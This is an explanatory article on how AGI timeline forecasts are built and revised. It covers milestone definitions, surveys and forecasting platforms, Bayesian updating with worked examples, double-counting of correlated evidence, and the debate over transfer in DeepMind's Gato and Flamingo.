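# How forecasts of artificial general intelligence should change when a new multi-modal system appears

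## What is an AGI timeline, and who makes them?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work people can do. An AGI timeline is a forecast of when such AI will first exist. Academic researchers, forecasting websites, company heads and bloggers all publish timelines, and many revise them when a striking new system comes out. As of late 2026, their dates range from 2027 to the middle of the century. The dates differ partly because forecasters disagree about AI, and partly because they use the term AGI for different milestones or quote different features of what is essentially the same forecast.

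### The parts of a timeline

Properly speaking, a timeline is a probability distribution: a chance for each year, with a share left over for "later, or never", all adding up to 100%. The single year in a headline is a summary of that distribution, and there is more than one way to summarise it. Suppose that at the start of 2027 an imaginary forecaster believes the following:

| AGI first arrives in | Chance |
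|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% |
| 2028 | 15% |
| 2029 | 10% |
| 2030 | 8% |
| 2031 | 7% |
| each year from 2032 to 2041 | 3% (30% in all) |
| after 2041, or never | 20% |

Her most likely single year for AGI, the mode, is 2028, though she gives only a 25% chance that it arrives by the end of that year. Her median, the year by which the chance reaches 50%, is 2031. The median is later than the mode because AGI could arrive only a few years earlier than she expects but many decades later.

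Readers sometimes mistake a forecaster's most likely year for a confident prediction. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a detailed scenario in which AI overtakes human researchers during 2027. In November 2025, they added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. In January 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, published *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which lists articles in the Guardian and elsewhere that had wrongly implied the group was confident in 2027.

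An AGI timeline can span more than a century, so quoting only its median year leaves out most of the forecast. Samotsvety (2023), a team of forecasters with a strong record on short-range questions, pooled the views of eight members and got a 10% chance of AGI by 2026, 50% by 2041 and 90% by 2164. The members' own medians ranged from 2034 to 2060. Two members gave no 90% year because they thought a catastrophe might well prevent AGI from ever arriving.

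### The milestones

A forecaster also needs a rule for deciding when AGI has arrived, and "the full range of intellectual work" is too vague for that. People have used more precise milestones, which differ a great deal.

The big surveys of AI researchers use high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, gives the median from the 2023 survey as 2047. In the same survey, the median for the full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later, although the two milestones sound nearly the same. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, offers only guesses about why. Respondents may have pictured people keeping a few jobs,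 such as the priesthood, or they may not have thought very hard about the questions. An earlier survey defined HLMI differently, as machines that do most professions as well as a typical human, which is a much lower bar.

Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI in 2016 by its effects, as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Forecasting its date therefore also means guessing how fast companies and governments will adopt new technology. Adoption can be slow, since Sarma and colleagues point out that American manufacturing took two to four decades to show the gains from electricity. So a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

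Forecasting websites need something a stranger can check. Metaculus, where members of the public post probabilities and build up a scored record, has run a question on "weakly general AI" since January 2020. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* sets out its four tests, each of which a typical college-educated person could pass easily:

- convince judges that it is the human in a Turing test (a conversation by text) of the kind that would have won the Loebner Silver Prize;
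- score at least 90% on a Winograd Schema Challenge, a multiple-choice test whose questions call for everyday knowledge of the world;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working only from images of the pages;
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen alone, with less than 100 hours of play.

One unified system has to pass all four tests. It should be able, for instance, to explain its reasoning on an exam problem or name the objects on the screen while it plays, so four specialist programs behind a single menu would not count. In June 2025, the community median on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was February 2027, with the middle half of the probability between November 2025 and December 2029. These dates are early, but the target is easy, since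 a system could pass all four tests and still be unable to do an office job.

Metaculus also has a stricter question, which adds robotics and other requirements. 80,000 Hours thinks the robotics test may make the question too hard and delay the date, since robots lag behind other kinds of AI. It also thinks the question is too easy because it doesn't test long projects or new scientific ideas. In February 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance that the criteria would be met by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033.

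The AI Futures Project instead defines its thresholds by what happens inside an AI company. Its Automated Coder is an AI so good at programming that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes a later threshold, the Superhuman AI Researcher, as roughly the point at which a company would prefer automated researchers alone to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The group cares about these thresholds because it expects AI that does AI research to speed up everything that follows. A company could reach both while most of the economy has changed little from the year before.

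The forecasts of 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher, 2033 for the stricter Metaculus question and 2047 for HLMI therefore answer different questions. HLMI covers every task, including AI research, so a consistent forecaster can hardly date it before the Superhuman AI Researcher. But there is no standard way to convert one forecast into another, and the gap between two groups' dates mostly reflects the difference between their definitions.

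### Why multi-modal systems start the argument

A multi-modal system is a single AI system that takes in or produces several kinds of data, such as text, images, sound, video or robot movements. A text-only chatbot would become multi-modal if it could also look at a photograph of a broken bicycle and explain how to repair it.

For most of the history of AI, each program did one job, such as playing chess or reading postcodes. A single system that chats, describes pictures and steers a robot arm seems to have the generality that those programs lacked. The milestones used in AGI forecasts also make such a system look like progress, because they include tests that a text-only system could not take. Two of the four tests for weakly general AI require vision, and the fourth also requires action. In the stricter question, which Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies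 onto a prediction market, the judges in a two-hour Turing test may send images and audio files as well as text.

The definition also covers how well the system does each thing, which can be very uneven. Sarma and colleagues describe an attempt by Dan Hendrycks and others to score AI models against a well-educated adult in ten areas of thinking, including reasoning, memory and perception. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with a severe weakness in long-term memory. Giving such a model the ability to see or handle objects widens the range of tasks it can attempt but doesn't improve its memory.

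### The forecasters

Surveyed researchers base their dates on firsthand knowledge of the technology, usually of one area, and on a judgement they may never have had to spell out before the survey. Because surveys cover thousands of researchers, they show how much the field disagrees. But as 80,000 Hours notes, publishing papers on one kind of algorithm does little to prepare someone to judge trends across all of AI. The 69-year gap between the answers to two similar questions also suggests that many of the answers are not firmly held.

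Crowd platforms such as Metaculus combine forecasts from anyone who wants to take part. Participants follow the news and can revise a forecast the same day, so these platforms are the natural place to look for reactions to a new system. But the participants are self-selected and probably more interested in AI than most people.

Superforecasters earned the name by answering scored questions, usually about geopolitics and due to be resolved within a year or so. They usually start with how often similar events happen. Some members of the Samotsvety team, for example, gave weight to Laplace's law, which estimates the chance of an event that has never occurred. After *n* years of failure, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(*n* + 2). Counting from 1956, when AI research got its name, 70 years of failure give 1/72, or about 1.4% a year. The team as a whole had been moving away from such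 rules towards direct questions, such as how progress would look year by year or whether a war over Taiwan would interrupt it. Its members had also spent much time using the newest systems.

Model builders write down their assumptions and calculate a timeline from them. The best-known early example is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report, which compared the computing power available for AI with estimates of what the human brain uses and arrived at a median of around 2050. Critics can change one number in a model and see how the forecast changes, but a forecast that depends on its inputs in this way can also shift a lot when they are updated. According to Sarma and colleagues, later analyses that put updated trends into models of this type got central estimates around 2030.

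Company leaders have seen systems that outsiders have not, but they also have money to raise, and they seldom define AGI carefully. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, now expects AGI in two to three years, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. He defines it as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. Leaders' forecasts are worth considering despite their incentives, because Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found their recent ones only a little too optimistic.

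Commentators also make timelines, mostly from other people's evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, collected some of their revisions that November and also reported many sceptics. One revision came from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. Some commentators' forecasts don't define the milestone. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report* for 2026, for example, ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027" and no definition. Lee (2026), in the Korean essay *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be scored?"), contrasts this prediction with those of forecasters who state their definition first.

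Two careful forecasts from 2026 show how much disagreement is left once the definitions are on the table. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a panel polled in April and May. AGI there meant a commercially available system that beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100 and, if so, a median year of 2050. Superforecasters said 2047. The "if so" matters. Multiplying the two expert answers gives a chance of only about 40% by 2050, and even odds do not come until the later 2050s. (This is rough, since the two figures are medians of separate answers.)

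In November, Lifland and colleagues forecast that the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive during 2027, and gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. The second milestone is, if anything, harder than the panel's, yet its forecast date is more than twenty years earlier. The panel's conditions on price and public availability might account for a few of those years, and the panel answered before the autumn's evidence that AI was already speeding up AI research. Most of the gap looks like disagreement about what AI will do.

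### Years in which AGI does not arrive

A forecast should change as time passes, not only when new systems appear. Each year that ends without AGI rules out one possible arrival year, and the forecaster has to share its probability among the possibilities that remain.

In the simplest case, a forecaster thinks that AGI, if it hasn't already arrived, has a 5% chance of arriving each year. The chance of no AGI for *n* years is then 0.95ⁿ, which falls to one half after about 13.5 years, so at the start of 2027 her median arrival date is the middle of 2040. If 2027 passes without AGI, the median is still 13.5 years away at the start of 2028, so it moves to the middle of 2041 even though her view of AI hasn't changed. The probability she gives to AGI by the end of 2036 also drops from 40% to 37%.

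Under some other distributions, the median date slips faster. The imaginary forecaster in the table gave a 25% chance that AGI would arrive in 2027 or 2028. If both years pass without AGI and she learns nothing else, her median moves five years, from 2031 to 2036. Under Laplace's law, the median is *n* + 1 years ahead after *n* years without AGI, so each further year without it moves the median date two years later. If a forecaster expects progress to build on itself, so that the yearly chance of AGI rises steeply, her median slips by less than a year for each year that passes without AGI.

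A forecaster who gives the same date a year later has therefore changed her forecast. Suppose that at the start of 2027 she put the chance of AGI at a constant 5% a year and gave 2040 as her date. If she still says 2040 at the start of 2028, she must have come to think during the year that AGI is more likely in any given year than she used to think.

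## How far should one system move a forecast?

A new system can move an AGI forecast only indirectly, by making one view of AI progress more credible and another less. This is because it doesn't rule out any arrival dates, as a year that passes without AGI does. A forecaster can calculate the size of the move with Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

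The rule is simplest to use with odds. The odds on a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a hypothesis with a 20% chance of being true has odds of 1 to 4. To update, the forecaster needs one more number, the likelihood ratio. This is the probability of the new evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Then:

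new odds = likelihood ratio × old odds

A new AI system can be strong evidence that AGI is near and still leave it improbable, if it was improbable enough before. *Bayesian Updating* (Orloff and Bloom, 2022), a set of MIT course notes, gives a medical example with rough figures. Marfan syndrome is a genetic disease of connective tissue that affects one person in 15,000. About 70% of people with the syndrome have at least one of its main eye problems, against 7% of everyone else, so finding such a problem has a likelihood ratio of 10. It raises the odds that the patient has the syndrome from about 1 in 15,000 to about 1 in 1,500, which means the patient still almost certainly doesn't have it.

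Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 doesn't change a forecast, however remarkable the evidence is. Only the ratio matters. In the example from Arbital's *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, a positive result from a medical test that comes out positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy is exactly as informative as one from a test with figures of 60% and 20%, because both ratios are 3 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* describes the general idea as evidence supporting a hypothesis by undermining its competitors.

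People often look at only one half of the likelihood ratio. The Royal Statistical Society (2001) issued a statement about the trial of Sally Clark, a British mother accused of murdering her two babies. A medical witness had told the jury that two cot deaths would happen in one in 73 million families like hers, and some newspapers reported this as the chance that the deaths were accidental. But two murders in one family are also very rare, so the jury had to compare the probability of the deaths under each explanation. Similarly, a commentator who argues that a new AI system would have been very improbable if AGI were far away still has to show that it would have been less improbable if AGI were near.

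### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster sorts her views about AI into two hypotheses. Under S, scaling present methods is enough: companies will reach AGI by training larger models with more data and computing power. Under N, AGI needs new ideas that nobody has had yet. She thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within ten years if S is true and a 5% chance if N is true. She gives S a probability of 30% and N 70%, so her overall chance of AGI within ten years is

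0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 18.5%.

A company then releases a system that can watch a video of someone assembling a bookcase, answer questions about it and guide a robot arm through the same job. She judges that a system this good had a 60% chance of appearing by now under S and a 30% chance under N. The likelihood ratio is 2, so the odds on S go from 3 to 7 up to 6 to 7, and its probability rises to 6/13, or about 46%. Her new chance of AGI within ten years is

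0.46 × 0.50 + 0.54 × 0.05 ≈ 26%.

The system has added about seven percentage points. Now suppose she had thought it very likely either way, 90% under S and 80% under N. The demonstration would be just as impressive, but the ratio would be only 1.125 and her ten-year chance would barely move, to about 20%.

| Chance of the system under S | Chance under N | Likelihood ratio | Probability of S afterwards | AGI within ten years |
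|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 2 | 46% | 26% |
| 6% | 3% | 2 | 46% | 26% |
| 90% | 80% | 1.125 | 33% | 20% |

An impressive system that both sides expected is therefore weak evidence. A 2025 debate, *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, centered on this point. The researcher Abram Demski, who gave about even odds to rapidly self-improving AI by 2029, noted that language models had gone from writing at roughly an elementary-school level in 2018 to roughly a graduate-school level in 2024. He argued that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped right around the human level. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen replied that the models learn from text that people wrote. If the method can only imitate its data, its performance should rise through the human grade levels and then stall. The rise was likely on both views, and Demski accepted that his argument failed as he had written it.

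Demski put more weight on a much more modest result. In the BabyLM Challenge, researchers train language models on about as much language as a person learns from, instead of a large part of the internet. After some changes to the design and repeated passes over the data, such models matched GPT-2, a system from 2019. Sceptics often argue that present methods are deeply flawed because they need far more data than people do. Their view made the BabyLM result unlikely, so it is better evidence than many demonstrations that look more impressive.

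The same system should also move different people's forecasts by different amounts, and a small change doesn't necessarily mean that someone is stubborn or badly informed. A sceptic who starts with only 5% on S, and agrees with every other number in the example, goes from a ten-year chance of about 7% to about 9%.

The system's failure to appear would also have been evidence. It had a 40% chance under S and a 70% chance under N, so the forecaster would have cut S to about 20% and her ten-year chance to about 14%. Weighted by the probability of each outcome, the possible rise and the possible fall cancel exactly, which is called conservation of expected evidence. A forecaster who wouldn't have lowered her forecast if the system had failed to appear therefore has no reason to raise it when the system does appear.

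### Counting the same evidence twice

New systems tend to arrive in clusters. Suppose four companies each release one in the same season, and each release on its own has a likelihood ratio of 2. A forecaster who multiplies the four ratios gets 16. Her probability for S rises from 30% to 87%, and her probability of AGI within ten years rises from 18.5% to 44%.

Orloff and Bloom explain that multiplying is valid only when the pieces of evidence are conditionally independent, meaning that once we assume a hypothesis is true, learning one piece doesn't change the probability of the others. AI releases rarely meet this condition. Companies buy the same chips, hire each other's staff and copy each other's techniques, so when one makes an advance, the rest often follow within months, whether or not scaling leads to AGI.

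Suppose all four systems rely on one new training technique. The first release still has a ratio of 2 (60% against 30%). After it, the chance that the other three all follow is 90% under S and 60% under N. The chance of seeing all four is therefore 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% under S and 0.3 × 0.6 = 18% under N, a joint ratio of 3. This raises the probability of S to 56% and the ten-year chance of AGI to 30%. Together, the three later releases added about half as much as the first.

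The figure of 1 in 73 million in the Clark case came from the same mistake. The witness squared the frequency of a single cot death, as if a second death in a family were independent of the first. The Royal Statistical Society objected that unknown genetic or environmental factors could make a second death much more likely.

People double-count even when they can see the overlap. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) paid volunteers to guess how many items an imaginary container held, using estimates from four equally reliable computers. In one round, one group saw the four estimates directly. They were 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the best guess was their average, 7.75. Another group saw the first computer's estimate, followed by its average with each of the others, which gave 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. These volunteers knew how the numbers were calculated and could have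 recovered the original estimates. Anyone who simply averaged the numbers they saw got 9.88, which was too high because all four included the 12.

Enke and Zimmermann use a scale where 0 is the correct answer and 1 is complete neglect of the overlap. The median was 0.68 among the 47 people who saw the overlapping messages and 0.05 among the 47 who saw the separate estimates. Higher pay hardly helped (the median was 0.65). The median fell to zero when there were fewer messages, and most people answered correctly when they saw both kinds of message and could compare them. The main difficulty was noticing the overlap, since the arithmetic was easy. A forecaster can guard against this by asking, before she counts a fourth release, how much it would have surprised her after the first three.

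Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives a good example of how to update a forecast in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026). Two coding models performed well above expectations, but on their own they "weren't much" of a reason to change the forecast, because some models are bound to be large jumps. Their successors then beat the expectations that those models had raised, and AI systems completed software projects that would take a person months. Redwood Research almost doubled its probability that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028, from about 15% to a bit below 30%. All the evidence together, not each model, multiplied the odds by roughly 2.3.

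### What a system is evidence about

Besides showing whether a method works, a new system can provide evidence about how fast AI is progressing, how much companies are spending, or how hard the milestone is. These affect different parts of the forecast distribution. Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, drew on all of them. Two years after her biological-anchors report, she put the chance of transformative AI at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her dates had moved earlier because she had lowered the bar for "transformative", training on short tasks looked more promising, and progress had been surprisingly fast. Possible regulation and the huge investment required were reasons for later dates.

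Evidence that a method works mainly changes the forecast for the early years. Irpan (2024), a machine-learning researcher, explains his own timelines using nearly the same two hypotheses as the worked example. In 2020 he gave AI a 10% chance of matching people at almost all economically valuable work by 2035, a 50% chance by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2070. By 2024 scaling had succeeded so often that he moved his 10% date up to 2028 and raised his chance for 2035 to 25%. He kept his 50% and 90% dates because he thought AGI won't take long if scaling keeps working and will take a while if it stops.

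A shift from N to S alone can't produce those numbers, because it also raises the chance of AGI by 2045. Irpan originally gave a 40% chance that AGI would arrive between 2035 and 2045, and he later lowered it to 25%. Either he had also come to expect a longer wait if scaling fails, or he didn't rework the later years.

A release can be evidence for one training method and against another. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) treats GPT-5 as some evidence that OpenAI saw little to gain from more pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from a vast body of text, compared with reinforcement learning, in which it learns from scored attempts at tasks. Its reasoning is that GPT-5 probably wasn't built on a much better pretrained model.

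One system shows how far AI has got, but estimating the pace of progress takes at least two. If the system is a year ahead of schedule and the pace hasn't changed, every date in the forecast moves a year earlier. If progress has become twice as fast, an arrival date ten years away moves five years closer and one thirty years away moves fifteen, so the latest dates in the forecast shift most. The 2026 forecast from Redwood Research treats being ahead of schedule and progressing faster as separate changes, but also links them, because AI that is further along is more useful to AI researchers and so should speed up progress.

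Companies can also get a better system by spending more on it, but they can't increase spending at the same rate for ever. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) studied what happens when growth in computing power slows. AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Both the time horizon and the computing power that goes into AI have grown exponentially since 2019, and in their model the two growth rates are proportional. Under OpenAI's own projection of its computing power, the model has AI reaching 80% reliability on month-long tasks seven years later than it would if the simple trend continued. The model leaves out the possibility that AI improves itself through better software alone. So if a system is good mainly because it was expensive, perhaps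 it should change a forecast more for the next few years than for the years after the spending boom.

Finally, a system may show that a milestone was easier than it looked. Redwood Research had expected AI's time horizon to be about four times longer on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas than on the standard tests. It turned out to be around twenty times longer. An AI can write its own tests for such tasks and keep trying until its work passes. AI's judgement on less clear-cut tasks was still poor and was improving more slowly. A forecaster should therefore expect a milestone based on easily checked programming a good deal sooner, but bring forward one that requires good judgement by less.

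### Guessed likelihoods and missing hypotheses

The 60% and 30% in the worked example are guesses, because nobody can look up how likely a given robot system would be if scaling were enough. Demski admits that his median is decades away after talking to some colleagues and only a few years away after talking to others.

Still, the answer is less sensitive to these guesses than it might seem. If the likelihood ratio is between 1.3 and 3, the forecaster's ten-year chance of AGI is between 21% and 30%. That range is enough to reject both "nothing has changed" and "AGI is almost here". In this example, no evidence for S could raise her ten-year chance above 50%, because that is her estimate if S is certain.

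Writing the guesses down also shows where people disagree. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) called a program that had taught itself superhuman Go in three days "an element of evidence" for his side of a long argument with the economist Robin Hanson over how suddenly AI could improve. A reader can't tell from that phrase whether the likelihood ratio is 1.1 or 5. Someone who had always expected a few more such programs, and thought AGI would need a great many of them, would put the ratio close to 1.

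Yudkowsky's later bet with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano was much clearer. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records that Christiano gave an AI an 8% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Christiano wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, a likelihood ratio of 2. A silver or bronze wouldn't change his mind, since he thought those much more likely.

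Christiano had also suggested that, if an AI won gold, observers who trusted him and Yudkowsky equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much. One commenter thought a 5% increase was closer to right, because both men had spent only a few hours on the question and the result would mostly test their hasty guesses about a mathematics contest, not their theories of AI. Christiano largely agreed and moved the suggestion to a footnote. Another commenter, a former contestant, pointed out that in some years a program could get most of the points with specialised solvers for geometry and algebra, which would make gold more likely without any great advance in general ability. AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025, and Christiano conceded. Publishing his numbers had already shifted the argument from whether AI would win to what a win would mean.

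Explicit numbers also make errors easier to find. Cotra's 2020 report had separate estimates for spending, the price of computing and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the computing needed. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* found that the estimates for spending and price were close, but that algorithms improved by about 200% a year, not the 30% she had estimated. She had said she spent the least time on this part, and at least one critic had singled it out. Correcting that number would have brought her forecast close to the later estimates of around 2030.

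Missing hypotheses are a more serious problem. S and N may both be badly described, and the truth may be something nobody has thought of. Philosophers deal with this by adding a catch-all, the hypothesis that every theory on the list is false. Ruhmkorff's *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* traces the idea to a 1970 paper by Abner Shimony. But nobody can say how probable a new system was under the catch-all.

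Suppose the forecaster reserves 20% for the catch-all and divides the rest in the old proportions, with 24% on S and 56% on N. S rises to 39% if the new system had a 30% chance under the catch-all, but only to 29% if it had a 90% chance. The odds between S and N are 6 to 7 in both cases. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* illustrates this general result with murder suspects. The evidence fixes the relative odds of the suspects on the list, whatever probability the detective gives to everyone else. So the forecaster can trust her comparison of S with N more than her final figure for either.

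Another possibility is that AGI does need new ideas, and they will come soon. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) uses the rule of thumb that the wait for the next breakthrough will probably be about as long as the time since the last one. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is nine years old, so the rule gives a 25% chance of another advance that large within three years. It gives the same chance of one as large as modern deep learning within about five years. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but most of that time went on scaling up, which companies have now done. Benson-Tilsen would reply that a strong mind needs many new ideas, not one, and that several such waits in a row could take decades.

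If the forecaster accepts part of the argument and raises the ten-year chance under N from 5% to 25%, her overall chance before the new system is 32.5% instead of 18.5%. The system then raises it to about 37%, a rise of four points instead of seven, because her ten-year chances under the two hypotheses are now closer together. Revising the chance under N moved her forecast by 14 points, twice as much as the new system did in the original example.

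## What do multi-modal systems show about general intelligence?

To choose a likelihood ratio for a new multi-modal system, a forecaster has to know what the system demonstrates. A network that chats, plays video games and steers a robot arm may have one general ability that it applies to all of these tasks, or it may have several hundred separate skills, like a phone with several hundred apps. A demonstration video would look the same in both cases, but the difference matters for timelines. Developers have to collect data for every job they want AI to do unless skills combine, in which case each new skill should require less data than the last.

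Researchers try to tell the difference by looking for positive transfer, where training on one kind of task or data makes a system better at another. A pianist, for example, will usually learn the organ faster than a beginner would. Transfer can also be negative, as when a tennis player's habits get in the way on a squash court. Much of the argument about transfer in multi-modal systems has been about Gato, which DeepMind published in May 2022.

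### How Gato works

Language models process text as tokens, which are whole numbers that stand for words or parts of words, and they learn by predicting the next token in a sequence. Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, extended this method to other kinds of data:

- They gave text the numbers from 0 to 31,999.
- They cut images into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and put the patches in reading order.
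- They gave button presses in Atari games numbers from 0 to 1,023.
- They scaled continuous quantities, such as the torque on a robot's joint, to lie between −1 and 1. They then rounded each one to the nearest of 1,024 levels, numbered from 32,000 to 33,023.

Gato processes everything as one long sequence. A single transformer with about 1.2 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) learns to predict the next item in the sequence when that item is text or an action, but it doesn't predict images.

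When Gato plays a game, its input starts with part of a recording of successful play, which indicates the task, followed by the current screen. The network produces a token, and the software converts it into a button press and adds the game's next screen to the input. Gato can control a robot arm with the same loop.

Gato scored over 50% on more than 450 of its 604 tasks, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is an expert. The expert was usually another AI program. For the games, simulations and robot, DeepMind mostly recorded specialist agents trained by reinforcement learning, then trained Gato to imitate their better attempts. Text and images from the web made up less than 15% of the training mix, and Gato's conversation was often superficial or wrong. The tasks were also less varied than their number makes them seem, since 254 of them were levels of one 3D environment, DeepMind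 Lab. Gato averaged 91% of the expert score there, compared with 31% on the standard Atari games.

### What Gato's skills gained from each other

Reed and colleagues tested transfer by keeping four tasks out of the training data. They trained smaller versions of Gato, with 364 million parameters, on different selections of the remaining data. Then they fine-tuned each version (trained it a little further) on up to 1,000 demonstrations of one of the four tasks. For comparison, they trained a network on the demonstrations alone.

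| New task | Best preparation | Effect of preparing with text and images only |
|---|---|---|
| Swinging a pole upright | All the data | None |
| Assembling parts with a simulated robot arm | All the data, by a smaller margin | Harmful |
| Collecting apples in the right order in DeepMind Lab | DeepMind Lab data (adding the rest made no difference) | Helpful |
| Boxing on the Atari | No preparation | Harmful |

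For the pole and robot arm tasks, training on the full mixture worked better than training only on data from the task's own environment, so other environments must have contributed. Text and images alone didn't help with either task, so the benefit probably came from other simulated bodies and machines. Text and images alone did help with the apple task, perhaps because DeepMind Lab looks fairly natural, whereas Atari boxing looks very different from the rest of the data.

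The results were weaker for stacking blocks in simulation. A version of Gato trained only on block stacking did best overall. Another version, trained only on a set of simple simulated bodies, beat full Gato both before fine-tuning and after a lot of it. Reed and colleagues concluded that Gato might not be using what it had learned from text when it adapted to robotics. Training on many kinds of tasks seems to have hurt Gato's performance on Atari games too. When the researchers trained a network of Gato's full size only on 51 Atari games, it beat the average human at 44 of them, while Gato did so at 23.

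Gato did transfer well between closely related tasks. All its original stacking data showed a red block going onto a blue one. The researchers then collected 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, which took less than three hours, and fine-tuned Gato on them along with some simulated ones. It succeeded 60% of the time on a real robot. A network trained from scratch on the blue-on-green data succeeded once in 200 attempts.

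### Flamingo's different design

DeepMind had published another multi-modal system, Flamingo, in April 2022. In *Flamingo*, Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022) joined two existing networks instead of training one network on everything. One had learned to match pictures with text, and the other was Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. The researchers froze both, so further training couldn't change them, and trained only the parts that connect them.

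The first connecting part condenses each picture or video, whatever its size, into 64 visual tokens. The other connecting parts are new layers, inserted between the language model's existing ones, that let the model use those tokens as it produces text. Flamingo multiplies the output of each new layer by tanh(α), where α is a number that starts at zero and changes during training. At first the new layers contribute nothing and Flamingo behaves exactly like the original language model, but visual information begins to affect the text as α moves away from zero.

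Flamingo could take on a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without further training. With 32 examples, it beat the best fine-tuned systems on six of 16 tests that use pictures and videos, although those systems had used around a thousand times as much data from the task. On OK-VQA, whose questions about pictures call for outside knowledge, it scored 57.8, against 54.4 for a system fine-tuned on 10,000 examples. On VQAv2, a broader set of questions about pictures, it scored 67.6, against 80.2 for a system fine-tuned on 444,000 examples.

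Gato couldn't learn from its prompt in this way. Its network takes in only 1,024 tokens at a time, and an image can use more than a hundred of them, so often only a few moments of a demonstration fit. In early tests on new environments, adding a demonstration to the prompt made no significant difference.

Flamingo also gives clear evidence of transfer from text to pictures. In a version with 3 billion parameters, Alayrac and colleagues replaced the trained language model with an untrained one and trained it along with the new layers. The overall score fell from 70.7 to 57.8. When they kept the trained language model but didn't freeze it, the score fell to 62.7, which they attributed to the model forgetting some of what it had learned from text. But Flamingo couldn't show whether pictures improve a model's use of language, because its language model was frozen and couldn't learn from them.

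### The dispute over Gato

Critics saw Gato as a store of existing skills. In *Gato's Generalisation* (2022), Oliver Sourbut, playing devil's advocate, argued that it was no more general than the collection of experts it had learned from. He guessed that Gato identifies its task from the form of the input, then switches to a largely separate skill. If so, DeepMind could have got the same abilities from a set of specialist programs and a rule for choosing between them.

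Gato had almost two million parameters for each of its 604 tasks, enough to store its skills separately. Sourbut points out that DQN, DeepMind's Atari program of the previous decade, needed only about a million parameters per game and learned without demonstrations. The length of Gato's task list is therefore weak evidence of general ability. DeepMind's plot of the network's internal activity shows separate clusters for different tasks, which fits Sourbut's guess that Gato stores its skills separately, but a system with general ability might well produce the same clusters, because it would also have to keep track of which task it was doing.

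The results for the pole, the robot arm and the blue-on-green blocks suggest that Gato gained something from combining its skills, although some critics said it gained nothing. But those gains seem to have come from related tasks, and a developer could get most of them by training on the related tasks alone. The results did not show that all the text and photographs helped the robot. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022), a review of research on AI that acts in physical or simulated surroundings, also judged that Gato did not yet fully benefit from its shared framework.

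Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, accepted that Gato showed little transfer. He would have been a bit surprised to see much transfer in such a small model trained on so few tasks, and he expected it to appear as developers trained larger models for longer on more tasks. DeepMind kept Gato small so that it could control a robot in real time. One commenter in a thread about *A Generalist Agent* on the forum LessWrong estimated that the computing for Gato's training cost about $50,000, compared with more than $11 million for PaLM, a Google language model from the same spring.

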